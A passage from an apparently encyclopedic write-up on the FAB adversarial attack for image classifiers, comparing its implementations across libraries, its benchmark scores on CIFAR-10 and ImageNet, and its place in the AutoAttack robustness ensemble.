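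DDN also shrinks and grows a ball around the image, but its loss is cross-entropy instead of a score difference. It still ranked first in $l_2$ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a minimum-norm attack doesn't need a score difference to do well on models whose probabilities haven't saturated.

### How much implementations differ

The original FAB code and the version in Adversarial Library scored within three points of each other on every model except k-winners-take-all. The Torchattacks version did much worse in $l_1$. On the undefended model, its success rate was 5%, compared with 94% for the original, although both made 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes. They probably ran the same search but returned different results from it.

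Other attacks varied more between implementations. In $l_2$, on the model by Wang and colleagues, FMN scored 96.4% in Adversarial Library and 48.0% in the Foolbox library. In $l_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD averaged 90.9% with the original code but about 26% in the ART library, whose version made five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

On ImageNet in $l_\infty$, APGD scored 97% in Adversarial Library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the Adversarial Library version used the DLR loss, while the original code used cross-entropy. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original code did very well with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and cross-entropy beat DLR on most ImageNet models in tests by Xie and colleagues.

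A middling score means little if the attack rarely succeeds. By the formula, an attack that never fools the model should score zero, but the Torchattacks version of APGD scored 66.2% in $l_2$ on the undefended model after a single forward pass and no backward passes. Its 5.2% success rate seems to come only from images that the model already got wrong. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of FAB and FMN in the table, where both attacks succeeded on at least 91% of images.

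On ImageNet, untargeted FAB would reach the limit of 2,000 passes before finishing its second iteration, because each iteration takes one backward pass for each of the 1,000 classes. Cinà and colleagues published scores for individual models only on CIFAR-10.

### FAB's place in AutoAttack

AutoAttack's standard version runs targeted FAB after the two APGD attacks and before Square Attack, so FAB can lower the final robust accuracy only by breaking images that both APGD attacks missed. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences leaves FAB out.

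In Croce and Hein's 2020 results, targeted FAB reduced robust accuracy 2.42 points further than targeted APGD did on the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang. Of the 10,000 test images, FAB must therefore have broken at least 242 that targeted APGD missed, although APGD on cross-entropy may already have broken some of them. This defence was unusual, and the gain on an ordinary adversarially trained model could be much smaller.

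To speed up AutoAttack, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues kept FAB but replaced targeted APGD, which they had identified as the component that used the most computation, with SuperDeepFool. At an $l_2$ budget of 0.5, the new ensemble computed 23% to 65% fewer gradients on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was lower on four of them, equal on one and 0.8 points higher on the other.

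On two models it fell by about four points, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD differed on only a few of 1,000 images. The experiment doesn't show how much FAB contributed, because FAB was in both ensembles.

Targeted APGD may seem to take more compute than targeted FAB partly because it runs earlier, when more images are left to attack. For an image on which every run fails, targeted APGD makes about as many backward passes as targeted FAB and fewer forward passes. With a more robust model, more images reach FAB, and FAB takes up a larger share of the running time.

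FAB remains in use as part of this ensemble, which Scionis and colleagues ran for their 2026 study of rankings.
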